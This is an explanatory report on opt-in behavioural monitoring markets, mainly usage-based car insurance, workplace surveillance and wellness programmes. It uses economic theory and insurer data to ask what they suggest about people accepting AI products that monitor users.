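# What opt-in behavioural monitoring markets show about accepting AI oversight of users

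## What opt-in monitoring is and where it is sold

Opt-in behavioural monitoring tracks a person's behaviour only after they actively agree to it. Car insurers, wellness programmes and some employers offer it, usually with money or convenience in return. In American car insurance, the practice dates from the late 1990s, when Progressive and GMAC began giving discounts to drivers who let a GPS and cellular system count their miles, according to *Telematics* (2026), an overview by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators.

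*Insurers try basing rates on individual cars' data*, a 2011 Los Angeles Times article, describes a driver who accepted a later version of the offer. Saman Jayasekara, a software programmer from New Jersey, was looking online for cheaper car insurance and found that Progressive might take up to 30% off the price if a device in Jayasekara's Hyundai reported miles, times of driving and sudden stops. Jayasekara plugged it in and after a month had a 23% discount. "Everybody is scared of being monitored," Jayasekara told the paper, but the discount made up for it.

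Other drivers have declined the same offer. Both choices bear on the newer question of whether people will accept AI products that watch them. Such products, or the companies behind them, already record what users do, score it and sometimes intervene, which this report calls AI oversight of users. Few AI companies have put a price on this oversight and let users choose whether to accept it. Insurers and some employers and health plans have done so with their own monitoring, so people's responses to those offers are worth studying, even though monitoring a driver differs from monitoring a chatbot user.

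### The three markets

Usage-based insurance is car insurance priced partly on recorded mileage or driving behaviour. Insurers monitor drivers through telematics, which are devices, apps or built-in car systems that record driving and send the data to the company. Progressive's Snapshot is a typical programme. According to Progressive's *Snapshot Plug-in Device Terms and Conditions* (2022), the driver plugs a small device into the port below the steering column, and it records speed, location, time and any unplugging. Progressive uses this data to work out mileage, acceleration and braking, and then calculates a driving score. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* defines a hard brake as slowing by about seven miles per hour or more within a second. Time spent driving between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends also counts towards the score.

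In most states, new customers who enrol in Snapshot get an immediate discount, then a personal rate at renewal. Most people end up with a discount, according to Progressive's *Snapshot FAQ*, though in some states risky driving can raise the rate. Progressive may also use the data to settle a claim, and the police or the other side in a lawsuit may request it. The device misjudges drivers too. The US consumer organisation Consumers' Checkbook reports that Progressive concedes the technology cannot recognise defensive driving, such as a sudden stop to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

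Programmes differ a good deal in what they watch and for how long. Pay-per-mile insurance needs the least. Nationwide's SmartMiles charges a fixed base premium each month, plus a rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven in the previous billing cycle, and it ignores anything beyond 250 miles in a day. With an invented base of $40 and a rate of 5 cents, a 600-mile month would cost $70. (Nationwide also gives up to 10% off for safe driving, so the mileage is not quite all it looks at.)

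Other insurers monitor drivers only for a trial period. Root tracks applicants through a phone app for a few weeks before it quotes a price, and advertises discounts of up to 44% for the safest drivers. Root says in its *Frequently asked questions* that it does not insure bad drivers, so applicants who drive badly during the trial can be refused insurance as well as the discount.

Tesla's Real-Time Insurance, by contrast, scores drivers continuously. Tesla combines up to 30 days of daily Safety Scores, weighted by mileage, and adjusts the next month's premium accordingly. In some states it also counts every mile under its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as a perfect 100. A driver who otherwise scores 80 and uses the software for half the miles therefore gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, and pays less. In those states, drivers can earn a discount for letting the software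 drive as well as for being monitored. Snapshot has also moved towards continuous monitoring. Under some earlier terms, monitoring stopped after one policy period of six or twelve months, but under the terms Progressive lists first for Ohio, it continues for the life of the policy.

At work, the employer does the monitoring and can record a much wider range of things. Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) surveyed 1,273 US workers, of whom 68% reported at least one form of electronic monitoring. The most common form was monitoring of work phones, tablets and computers. Cameras, productivity tracking and location tracking were each reported by between 27% and 45% of workers. Employers seldom pay workers separately for being monitored. Workers get the job and sometimes protection, as when a hotel gives its housekeepers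 a GPS tracker with a panic button. They can also lose pay, shifts, promotion or the job itself because of the monitoring. When asked what the technology was for, 42% of workers agreed that it protected health and safety, and 31% agreed that it served to discipline people.

In the same survey, 46% of workers who reported productivity tracking "all the time" said they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those who reported none. It is not possible to tell from a survey whether the tracking caused this, since employers who want speed may also be the ones who track, but the gap remained after Equitable Growth adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces. The survey found no such link with harm for monitoring meant to support workers.

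In wellness programmes, the maker of the wearable device, the company that runs the programme, the health insurer and the employer all share in monitoring workers' health habits. WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits professionals, traces one of the first such schemes to 2013, when BP America gave its workers step counters. Since 2023, UnitedHealthcare has let eligible members and their spouses earn up to $1,000 a year each for goals such as walking 5,000 steps in a day or tracking their sleep for 14 nights. That is large compared with the $1,672 a year that the average covered worker pays towards single coverage, according to the *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) from KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Workers risk missing the reward and give up some control over intimate data. Steven Noeldner of the consultancy Mercer told WorldatWork that an outside firm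 usually removes identifying details before the employer receives any data, though someone in the chain must still be able to identify each worker to pay the reward.

Wearables are a small part of this market. KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2023) found that 10% of firms with 50 or more workers and a health plan collected data from apps or wearables, about the same as in 2019. Questionnaires and one-off screenings of weight, blood pressure or cholesterol are far more common. In KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025), 53% of large firms with health benefits offered the questionnaire and 43% the screening, and most of those firms attached rewards or penalties. Fewer firms pay for results. KFF's *Health Screening and Health Promotion and Wellness Programs* (2024) reports that 14% of large firms with a screening programme tied money to meeting a health target. Much of the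 wellness market therefore involves a form and a blood test, which are less intrusive than a device that reports every trip.

### Recording, scoring and intervening

A person may put up with one kind of monitoring and object to another, so it helps to separate what a monitor does.

Recording means keeping data on what someone did. Nationwide's mileage count involves almost only recording. An AI provider that stores its users' conversations is also recording.

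Scoring means turning those data into a judgement that somebody can act on, as Tesla does with its Safety Score. An AI provider scores its users when, for instance, its software rates conversations for signs of fraud.

A monitoring system intervenes when it warns, blocks or redirects a person during the behaviour it monitors. The Snapshot device beeps when a driver brakes hard, and sensors in some hospital badges remind staff to wash their hands between patients. A chatbot intervenes when it breaks off an answer and gives the number of a crisis line. A higher premium at renewal does not count as intervention, because it comes months after the driving and leaves the driver free to act at the time.

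The older opt-in products mostly record and score behaviour and rarely intervene in it. A device that beeps at a driver does not slow the car. Progressive tells drivers that its app will not limit what their phones can do on the road, although it counts handheld use against them. An AI product that refuses a request or locks an account intervenes much more. Stronger intervention is common at work, where about a third of the workers in the Equitable Growth survey said an automated system assigned their tasks at least some of the time, but few of those workers had a say in it.

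### How free the choice is

Monitoring arrangements differ in how much choice they give people. Opt-in monitoring starts only when a person agrees to it. Opt-out monitoring runs by default, but a person can switch it off. When monitoring is a condition of service, a person can refuse it only by giving up the job, policy or product.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Cost of refusing | Examples |
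|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No monitoring | The discount or reward, if there is one | Snapshot at sign-up; most wearable rewards; Tesla's score in California |
| Opt-out default | Monitoring runs | The effort of switching it off, sometimes a charge | Many settings in consumer software; in effect, Snapshot after the first 45 days |
| Condition of service | Monitoring runs | The job, policy or product | Most workplace monitoring; Tesla's Real-Time Insurance |

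Most usage-based insurance is opt-in, but the terms vary by insurer and state. Tesla's Real-Time policy uses a driving score to set the price. In California, Tesla sells a different policy, and drivers may ask for a score "for educational purposes only". Consumers' Checkbook says Root and Metromile require monitoring of every customer. Root's requirement has exceptions, however, since it uses no telematics in California or Maryland and now measures its advertised saving against the rate for people who skip the trial.

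A programme can also become less optional after the customer has joined. A Snapshot driver who leaves within 45 days loses only the sign-up discount. After that, under Progressive's terms, a score already earned may continue to set the price, and a driver who leaves before the company has enough data may face a surcharge in some states. In Ohio, if a customer provides driving data from another approved source when buying the policy, declining Snapshot does not remove that data from the price.

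Financial incentives also make it harder to judge how voluntary a programme is. A $500 reward for joining and a $500 charge for not joining create the same gap between workers who wear the wristband and those who don't, and KFF's surveys count incentives and penalties together. Wellness programmes are nominally opt-in, but the larger the sum, the fewer workers can afford to refuse. Refusing is also easier when there are good alternatives. A driver who dislikes Tesla's terms can get a quote from another insurer in an evening, whereas a worker who dislikes an employer's cameras has to find another job.

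Most workplace monitoring is not opt-in, which limits what it can show about acceptance. A worker who stays has accepted monitoring only as part of a job that also includes the wage, hours, colleagues and commute. Some have not accepted it even in this sense, because US employers in most settings do not have to disclose monitoring, as Equitable Growth notes. A high rate of monitoring at work is therefore evidence of what employers do rather than what workers accept. Workplace evidence is more useful for learning how people behave when monitored and what makes them resist.

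### Joining, changing, and the evidence for each

Take-up is the share of people offered a monitoring programme who join it. If an insurer makes the offer to 1,000 drivers and 200 plug in the device, take-up is 20%. This is an imperfect measure of how people feel about being monitored, because a driver who never opened the email counts as a refusal and one who joined for the money may still dislike the monitoring. Each figure also applies only to one offer at one price, so low take-up could reflect either a poor discount or a dislike of being watched.

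The incentive effect is the change in a person's behaviour caused by being monitored, as when a driver brakes more gently because a monitoring device is in the car. Careful drivers are also more likely to volunteer, so a difference in who joins can be mistaken for this effect. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated the two using a large US insurer's records. Drivers who joined made 30% fewer claims while the device was installed than in later periods, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*. This comparison follows the same drivers over time, so a difference in who joined cannot explain the result.

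Such a change is mostly welcome on the road, though according to Consumers' Checkbook, testers at Consumer Reports warned that some drivers might roll through stop signs to avoid being marked down for hard braking. It is less clearly welcome with an AI product. A user who knows that someone may read the conversation might abandon a plan to commit fraud, or might not ask an embarrassing medical question.

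No single kind of evidence settles why people accept or refuse monitoring. Economic theory predicts what should happen if people care about price, risk or privacy, including how volunteers may put pressure on those who hold back, but it doesn't measure how many people have each motive. Insurers' records are the natural source for that because they cover real customers with money at stake, but they rarely include a customer's reason for declining.

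Randomised trials assign the monitoring or the payment by chance, so they are the best guide to cause and effect. However, the participants have often already agreed to take part, so people who would refuse outright are missing. Experiments on monitored workers can measure effort, honesty and resentment under observation, but usually without giving anyone a free choice about being monitored. Choice experiments, in which people pick between invented offers, can put a price on products that nobody sells yet, and surveys can collect people's reasons. In both, respondents usually have nothing at stake when they answer. Strikes, lawsuits and bans take effort and risk, so they are better evidence of how strongly people felt, but they are a skewed sample because programmes that people quietly tolerate seldom make the news.

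## Economic theory: why people accept or refuse monitoring

Economists treat joining a monitoring programme as a trade between money and everything a person dislikes about being monitored. A person joins if

S + D > M + R

Here S is the sign-up reward, D is the expected later discount, M is the monitoring disutility and R is the cost of a possible bad score. Jin and Vasserman used a fuller version of this comparison to model the drivers in their insurer's records, but this short version shows what each term does.

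### What goes into the decision

The sign-up reward is certain and immediate. In optional car insurance programmes, it is typically 10% or 15% of the premium, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*. Careless drivers get the same reward as careful ones.

The later discount depends on the score, so drivers have to estimate it. A driver with a 70% chance of getting $100 off has an expected discount of $70. These estimates are rough because insurers seldom explain their formulas. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied told drivers which habits counted and gave the average and range of the discounts, but did not explain how it calculated a discount from those habits.

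Monitoring disutility is the money value drivers place on avoiding the loss of privacy, the effort of driving more gently and the bother of the device. Jin and Vasserman estimate it at $93 for the average driver. They infer it from how many fewer people join than the financial terms would predict. Drivers who misunderstood the offer therefore raise the estimate, as do those who hate being tracked.

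The last term, R, covers reclassification risk, the risk that monitoring leads the company to treat someone as a worse customer than it had assumed. Some drivers are riskier than their age and claims record suggest. Others get a bad score by mistake, or because of their circumstances. A nurse who drives home carefully at 2 a.m. still loses marks under a formula that penalises night driving. If the chance of a $60 surcharge is 30%, its expected cost is $18, but a cautious driver may treat it as a much larger cost.

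Suppose the insurer also pays $30 for signing up, and the driver's disutility from monitoring is $60. The driver joins, because the benefits are $30 + $70 = $100 and the costs are $60 + $18 = $78. A driver with a disutility of $90 would refuse the same offer. So would a driver with a disutility of $60 who fears a surcharge enough to count that risk as $45 instead of $18.

Jin and Vasserman found that reclassification risk put off few drivers, because most were only moderately averse to risk. However, they assumed that drivers know how risky they are, so the only uncertainty in their model comes from errors in the score. People who are unsure how well they drive face more uncertainty about their score than the model includes.

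The comparison also explains why careful drivers volunteer more often. They expect bigger discounts and have less reason to fear a surcharge. This is advantageous selection, the reverse of the usual worry in insurance that the people most likely to claim will buy the most cover. The pattern could fail to appear if careful drivers disliked monitoring more than other drivers did, but in Jin and Vasserman's estimates they disliked it slightly less, which strengthened the effect.

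### Unravelling, with five drivers

The price of refusing monitoring may rise as more people opt in, though the analysis so far has treated it as fixed. When careful drivers leave the ordinary pool for monitored policies, those who remain cost more on average to insure.

This can lead to unravelling, which economists usually trace to two 1981 papers, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable, so a salesman with an excellent product shows the evidence. Once the salesmen who stay silent no longer include those with excellent products, a salesman with a good one has reason to show his evidence too, and so on down to the worst.

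The same thing can happen with five drivers who cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year. Monitored drivers pay their own cost, and unmonitored drivers pay the average cost of the unmonitored group. To keep the sums simple, monitoring measures each driver's cost exactly, doesn't change how anyone drives and comes with no sign-up reward, and drivers join only if it leaves them better off. Before the programme starts, everyone pays $800.

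| Case | Round | Price without monitoring | Who joins (saving on premium) | Who is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disutility | 1 | $800 | $400 driver (saves $400), $600 driver (saves $200) | $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
| | 2 | $1,000 | $800 driver (saves $200) | $1,000, $1,200 |
| | 3 | $1,100 | $1,000 driver (saves $100) | $1,200 |
| | 4 | $1,200 | Nobody | $1,200 |
| Disutility of $250 | 1 | $800 | $400 driver (saves $400) | $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
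| | 2 | $900 | $600 driver (saves $300) | $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
| | 3 | $1,000 | Nobody: the $800 driver would save only $200 | $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
| Disutility of $250, price held at $800 | 1 | $800 | $400 driver (saves $400) | $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 |
| | 2 | $800 | Nobody: the $600 driver would save only $200 | $600, $800, $1,000, $1,200 |

With no disutility from monitoring, every driver except the worst accepts it, and the worst gains nothing by refusing because the price is $1,200 either way. With a disutility of $250, the process stops after two of the five drivers join. If the insurer also holds the unmonitored price at $800, only one joins.

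In the middle case, the $600 driver joins freely, which is the right choice at the prices on offer. But this driver now pays $600 and bears $250 of disutility, a total of $850, which is $50 worse than the $800 paid before the programme existed. The three drivers who refused are each $200 worse off. Only the $400 driver gains, by $150.

When the insurer holds the price at $800, drivers who refuse monitoring lose nothing, and the one who joins does so only for the discount. How voluntary a programme is depends on what happens to the price for those who refuse, as well as on whether people can say no. At $800, the insurer loses $400 on the four unmonitored drivers, who pay $3,200 and cost $3,600. An insurer might cover that loss from its profit margin, or from the claims it avoids if people drive better while monitored. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied did keep the price for unmonitored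 drivers unchanged, mainly because some state regulators disliked any increase.

The outcome can also depend on where the process starts. Suppose each of the five drivers stands for thousands of similar ones, so that one person's choice does not affect the price. The insurer begins by monitoring everyone, then lets people leave and quotes $1,200 to those who do. With a disutility of $250, the $1,000 and $1,200 drivers leave, and their price settles at $1,100. The $800 drivers stay because their premium and disutility total $1,050. Three of the five groups now accept monitoring instead of two, although the drivers and their dislike of monitoring are the same.

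In *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality*, Liu, Sockin and Xiong (2023) modelled online platforms and found a similar pattern. Some consumers in the model have trouble resisting tempting products and want to hide this from advertisers. They can hide it by keeping their data private if many other people do the same, but if everyone else shares, refusing reveals it, so they share too. High take-up may therefore partly reflect how many other people joined.

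### Can disclosure become compulsory in effect?

In the law review article *Unraveling Privacy*, Peppet (2011) argued that this process threatens privacy in general. At the time, Progressive's programme had only about 10,000 customers. Peppet expected companies to start by offering discounts to volunteers and later to treat refusal as a sign of something to hide. Everyone would then have to disclose or face a penalty, even though no law required disclosure.

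Peppet's main argument is that control over their own data does little to protect people, because a company can ask them to hand it over and draw conclusions if they refuse. Peppet quotes an executive of Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Once masses of people have joined, the executive said, "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

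Peppet gives several reasons why unravelling does not always happen. Disclosure may cost too much, or the buyer may not know whether the seller has the information. Buyers can also fail to treat silence as bad news. Before US law required nutrition labels on salad dressing, low-fat brands carried them and fattier ones did not, and shoppers had trouble telling a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Social norms can also prevent unravelling. When colleges made admission test scores optional, some Black and female applicants withheld respectable scores, possibly because they considered the test unfair.

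Peppet thought these obstacles would do little to stop an insurer. Sensors were getting cheaper, and insurers know that every driver has driving habits to reveal and are good at drawing conclusions when a driver doesn't reveal them. To Peppet, norms seemed better at restraining gossip than at protecting information worth money.

Peppet may have given too little weight to dislike of monitoring. A cheaper sensor lowers the cost of sending the data, but it doesn't make drivers dislike being tracked any less. In the example, the $250 disutility alone was enough to keep three of the five drivers out.

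Competition is the other obstacle. Drivers must have liability insurance, so an insurer with no rivals could force everyone into monitoring by charging refusers enough. With rivals, many of those refusers would buy their insurance elsewhere. Jin and Vasserman calculated that the most profitable prices for the insurer they studied would have included a surcharge of only 2.7% on drivers who refused and a discount of 22.1% on the first premium for those who signed up. On those figures, an insurer profits from attracting drivers to monitoring but gains very little by penalising refusal.

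This is good evidence against Peppet's prediction for the market they studied, but the market has changed. The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed and uses data from three Midwestern states where no rival offered monitoring until late 2016. Nine of the ten largest US insurers now have a programme, according to Consumers' Checkbook. Jin and Vasserman expected their results to hold after such a change because so few drivers joined. If many more drivers joined, rivals' pools of unmonitored drivers would also become riskier, and a driver who refused monitoring would find fewer cheap alternatives. Peppet's argument is stronger still where people cannot easily go elsewhere, as when an employer starts rewarding workers for wearing a tracker.

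Peppet points out that a government ban on asking for information seldom stops unravelling, because people whose information is favourable volunteer it anyway. Regulating the terms offered to people who refuse deals with the problem more directly.

*Paying Consumers for Their Data* (Chen, 2025) models such a rule for a digital company with no competitors. The company wants to charge people who withhold their data, much as Meta did in Europe from 2023, when it asked Facebook and Instagram users to pay a fee or consent to data collection. The European Commission objected and wanted Meta to serve refusers free. In Chen's model, fewer people share their data when the company serves refusers free, just as fewer drivers joined when the insurer held its price at $800. The company also earns less and offers a worse product, though consumers may still be better off overall. For a free AI product,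 whatever the unmonitored version lacks plays the role of the refuser's premium.

### Two reasons for refusing

People can refuse monitoring because they dislike observation in itself, or because they expect the observer to use the information against them. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, calls these intrinsic and instrumental preferences, a distinction that Lin traces to work by Becker in 1980. A person shares data if

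P > c + t

where P is the payment for the data, c is the intrinsic preference and t is the instrumental one. The instrumental preference is what the person expects to get by staying silent, minus what they expect once the company knows the truth. It is negative for people who would benefit from being known.

An insurer cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a driver is risky or dislikes being observed, as two of the drivers in the example show. The unmonitored price is $800 and there is no payment for joining. Monitoring would save the $600 driver $200, so t is –$200, but being observed bothers this driver as much as losing $250 would. The sum is $50, which is more than zero, so the driver refuses. The $1,000 driver doesn't mind being observed but also refuses, because monitoring would reveal their risk and raise their price by $200.

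The insurer could separate these motives by changing what it does with the data. Suppose it offers both drivers a flat $50 to be recorded and credibly promises not to change their premiums, whatever it learns. The $1,000 driver no longer risks a higher premium and accepts. The $600 driver still refuses, and will until the payment exceeds $250. Lin's experiment and others like it separate the motives in roughly this way.

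The saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear assumes that every refusal is instrumental. Lin works out when the assumption gives the wrong answer. Let σt be the spread of instrumental preferences across people, σc the spread of intrinsic ones and ρ the correlation between the two, which runs from –1 to 1. The people who share will be the ones with good news, as the saying implies, only if

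ρ + σt/σc > 0

If people differ more in what they stand to lose than in how much they value privacy, σt/σc is above 1 and the condition always holds. If instrumental preferences are only half as spread out as intrinsic ones, the ratio is 0.5, and the pattern reverses when ρ is below –0.5. The people with the most to gain from sharing then also value privacy the most, and those who refuse are on average better risks than those who join.

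Even one person who dislikes being monitored can change the result for others. In the five-driver example, if the $400 driver would pay up to $500 a year to avoid monitoring and the others don't mind it, the $600 driver joins first, which raises the unmonitored price to $850. The $800 driver joins next, which raises it to about $867, and then nobody else joins. The $400 driver pays about $467 a year extra to avoid monitoring. This keeps the unmonitored price below what the $1,000 and $1,200 drivers cost to insure, so they benefit from hiding their risk. An insurer that treated all three unmonitored drivers as bad drivers would be wrong about the $400 driver, who is the safest of the five.

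Fear of secondary use is hard to classify as intrinsic or instrumental. Lin counts a vague worry about misuse, such as identity theft, as intrinsic if it is unrelated to the company's stated purpose. But someone who worries about leaks might accept monitoring if the company stored less data, while someone who simply hates being watched would not. A large intrinsic preference measured this way may therefore include objections that a company could address.

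### When the payment is less than the harm

In simple cases, the money people accept for their data makes up for the loss. In Chen's model, the company pays everyone who agrees the same amount, which is just enough to persuade the most reluctant of them. The others mind less, so they come out ahead.

The conclusion is less safe when a company sells the data on. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) models a monopolist that can pass its customers' records to a third party, such as an advertiser. Suppose the seller starts doing this and cuts its price by $5, just enough to keep a customer who was barely willing to buy. A keener customer gets the same $5 cut. If that customer would need $8 to make up for the data use, they are $3 worse off but still buy. If they would need only $2, they are $3 better off. The price cut alone does not show whether keener customers mind the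 data use more or less.

Dworczak and colleagues also consider a seller that can make enforceable promises about data. It may offer a cheaper version that allows the sale of customers' data and a more expensive one that does not. Without such promises, customers have to accept the sale of their data as a condition of getting the product. Whether they get a choice therefore depends largely on someone being able to check that the seller keeps its word.

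The gap between payment and harm can be much wider when one person's data reveals something about other people. Economists call this a data externality. Suppose Ann and Ben have such similar tastes that a shop can learn what both would pay from data about either one, and that it then raises its prices, costing each of them $50. If Ann expects Ben to sell his data, she expects to lose the $50 whatever she does, so she will sell her own data for $1. Ben reasons the same way about Ann. The buyer pays $2 for data that does $100 of harm, although neither would have sold for $1 if they had been sure the other would refuse.

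Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, worked this out for any number of consumers. The buyer has to compensate each person only for the difference their own data makes. As more people sell, each one adds less to what the buyer already knows, so the payment per person shrinks, and the total may shrink too. This could help explain why people who say they care about privacy give up their data for very little, and it means a low price is poor evidence that the harm is low.

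Data externalities can also benefit people, as when shared data helps a map service find the fastest route or helps shoppers discover products they like. In the model, sharing does harm when people have similar tastes and already know their own well, since the seller then learns more than they do. It helps when people are unsure what they want and can learn it from other people's data. Buying data may be profitable when sharing does harm and unprofitable when it helps, so the market can produce too much sharing or too little. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2022. In Chen's summary, they found that platforms tend to collect too much data, and that under some conditions people would be better off if the market for data shut down.

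Car insurance only partly fits these models. Bergemann and colleagues assume a single data buyer that pays cash and resells what it learns to a shop with no competitors. Drivers do get money for their data, but Jin and Vasserman's insurer used the records itself and kept them from its rivals. An externality would arise if an insurer used volunteers' records to raise prices for other people who live in the same places or drive at the same hours. Those people would pay more because of monitoring they had refused, and the discounts offered to volunteers would not reflect that loss.

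## Insurers' records: who joins, who finishes and what they gain

Jin and Vasserman's study of one insurer is the fullest test of this theory on real customers. They obtained the insurer's records on more than a million drivers in 22 US states from 2012 to 2016, when it introduced monitoring. The records included the prices each driver was offered, the policy the driver chose and any later claims. They also collected the prices that the insurer's five largest rivals in each state would have quoted the same driver on the same day.

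Rivals' prices matter because a driver who turns down monitoring may have found a cheaper policy elsewhere. Without those prices, the driver's choice would look like a dislike of being monitored. Jin and Vasserman excluded policies that covered more than one driver or car. The average driver was 33 and paid $632 every six months.

### Who joins and who finishes

The insurer offered monitoring once, to new customers, who had to decide before they saw its prices for different levels of cover. Those who accepted got a sign-up discount averaging 4.6% and received a device in the post. They had until the end of the fifth month to record 100 to 150 days of driving. Drivers who finished got a renewal discount averaging 7%, which continued at later renewals. The insurer could instead impose a surcharge for a bad score, but rarely did.

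Between 10% and 20% of new customers finished, depending on the state and the date. Of those who started, 27% gave up, which implies that between 14% and 27% of new customers started.

Of the drivers who dropped out, 97% did so during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told drivers what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. Anyone who left later got the maximum surcharge. Jin and Vasserman therefore treat the dropouts as having changed their minds once they knew what monitoring would earn them. The dropouts went on to make only 4% fewer claims than drivers who had never joined.

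A second set of records comes from an insurer with more generous terms. In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017; final version in *Marketing Science*, 2019) followed 135,540 people who asked a major US insurer for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. This insurer never raised anyone's price because of monitoring. Drivers got an average of 5% off for signing up and could earn a permanent discount of up to 25%, averaging 12%. About 30% joined.

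More than a third of those who joined unplugged the device before the 26 weeks ended, so only about 19% of all customers completed the period. The timing suggests that many of those who left early were not rejecting monitoring. Only 4% of joiners left in the first ten weeks, but 15% left in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer updated their discount. From that point a driver could unplug the device and keep a permanent discount based on the driving so far. Some drivers evidently thought this discount was enough, although it was smaller, on average, than the one for staying to the end.

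The early leavers were slightly older than the other joiners, paid lower premiums and were much less likely to renew their insurance. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that the device, its beeping or the loss of privacy may have bothered them more than they had expected, but the records don't include their reasons for leaving.

Joiners were 39 on average and refusers 49, and the insurer's ordinary formula rated joiners as worse risks. Young drivers pay high premiums partly because they have no driving record, so they have more to gain from proving that they drive well. They may not mind monitoring any less than older drivers do. At Jin and Vasserman's insurer, older drivers minded it less, as did more educated drivers and those with newer cars.

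About 70% of customers declined monitoring even when it could not raise their premiums, so fear of a surcharge cannot explain their refusals unless they misunderstood the offer. The refusals should not all be attributed to privacy, though, because drivers also pass up savings that don't involve monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer, about three times their $93 estimate of the disutility of monitoring.

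### Separating careful drivers from careful driving

At the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied, drivers who finished the monitoring programme made fewer claims than similar drivers who had refused it. Because the monitoring was temporary, Jin and Vasserman could separate advantageous selection (safer drivers opting in) from the incentive effect (drivers taking more care while monitored). Careful drivers should stay careful after the device is removed, whereas those who took care only because they were monitored have no reason to continue.

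The average driver made about 0.05 liability claims per half-year, or one every ten years. During the half-year of monitoring, monitored drivers made 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored ones, after allowing for age, car, location and the other factors the insurer used to set prices.

The study then compared monitored drivers' claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers as a baseline because claims can change for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Relative to that group, monitored drivers' claims per half-year rose by 0.009 once the device was gone. The incentive effect therefore accounts for 0.009 of the original 0.014, or 64%. The other 0.005 remained after monitoring and reflects who had joined.

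The 30% figure comes from the same calculation. The rise of 0.009 means claims were 23% lower during the monitored half-year than afterwards. But the device was in the car for only 142 days on average. If it had been there for the whole half-year, the reduction would have been about 23% × 182/142, or 29.5%. The 30% figure appears in Jin and Vasserman's 2019 draft and in the current abstract.

Jin and Vasserman checked whether the two groups' claims might have diverged anyway by repeating the comparison for later half-years, when neither group had a device. They found no such difference. If many drivers had quit monitoring because of an accident, those who finished would look safer than they were. But only 13 of more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers fell within a week of the driver quitting.

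The estimate applies only to people who chose monitoring, and those who refused may be less able to change how they drive. It also does not distinguish the effect of money from the effect of being observed, because a driver might brake more gently to earn a discount or just because the device is there, with the same effect on claims.

The scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. Among drivers who finished monitoring, the best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims than drivers who had refused it, while the worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. Many high-risk drivers had therefore volunteered, which would not have happened if everyone knew how they compared with other drivers and joined only for a lower renewal price. The sign-up discount may have attracted some of them.

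Soleymanian and colleagues had daily readings from the devices, which showed what drivers did differently in a way that claims do not. Hard braking changed the most. The average driver braked hard 5.5 times a day in the first week and fewer than 3 times a day by the last. Part of this drop came from hard brakers leaving the programme. When Soleymanian and colleagues removed that effect by comparing drivers with their own first week, the reduction was 21%.

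Average mileage stayed at about 27 miles a day, and the youngest drivers increased theirs by almost a mile a day. Soleymanian and colleagues think this is because braking gently is little trouble, while driving less means giving up trips or finding another way to get to work. Both braking and mileage affected the score, so the result suggests that monitoring changes habits that are easy to change.

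The drivers' hard braking fell mostly in the first six weeks, and their overall driving score kept improving until about week 11. Both improvements held while the device was in the car. Younger drivers improved more than older ones, and drivers over 65 barely improved.

The beeps and weekly emails may have taught people to drive better, but the prospect of a discount probably helped too. Drivers improved more in "no-fault" states, where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the accident. Premiums are usually higher in those states, so the same percentage discount is worth more. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because no-fault states can differ from other states in ways that also affect driving.

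Soleymanian and colleagues also had no readings from before the device was installed, or from people who refused it. If drivers became more careful on the first day, the 21% figure leaves out that improvement. If new customers drive more gently as they get used to a new car, the figure includes some improvement that monitoring did not cause. Their results fit well with Jin and Vasserman's, but neither study can confirm the other exactly, because Soleymanian and colleagues measured braking while Jin and Vasserman measured claims.

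Jin and Vasserman mention a parallel in life insurance, John Hancock's Vitality programme, which tracks exercise and other health habits and rewards them with discounts. Their method would be hard to repeat there because a life insurer may wait decades for a claim, while a car insurer can count accidents within six months. A life insurer therefore has to judge its programme largely by customers' habits, and a rise in recorded exercise could also mean that people are wearing the tracker more often.

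### Whether the discount makes up for being monitored

Jin and Vasserman's insurer charged an average premium of $632 per half-year. On that premium, the average discount of 4.6% for signing up to monitoring is worth about $29, and the average renewal discount of 7% is worth about $44 in each later half-year.

| Half-year | Discount | Total so far | Total minus $93 disutility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29 | $29 | –$64 |
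| 2 | $44 | $73 | –$20 |
| 3 | $44 | $117 | +$24 |

An average driver who finishes therefore comes out ahead only in the third half-year. If drivers look just one year ahead when they choose, as Jin and Vasserman assume, the average driver compares $73 of discounts with $93 of disutility and refuses. About half of all drivers have a disutility between $80 and $105, so fewer than a quarter would find $73 enough, which is consistent with the low take-up.

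The sum simplifies a good deal, though. It gives every driver the average discount, but a very careful driver would earn more and might come out ahead within the year. It also uses the average disutility of monitoring across all drivers, but volunteers probably mind it less. It leaves out savings from having fewer accidents.

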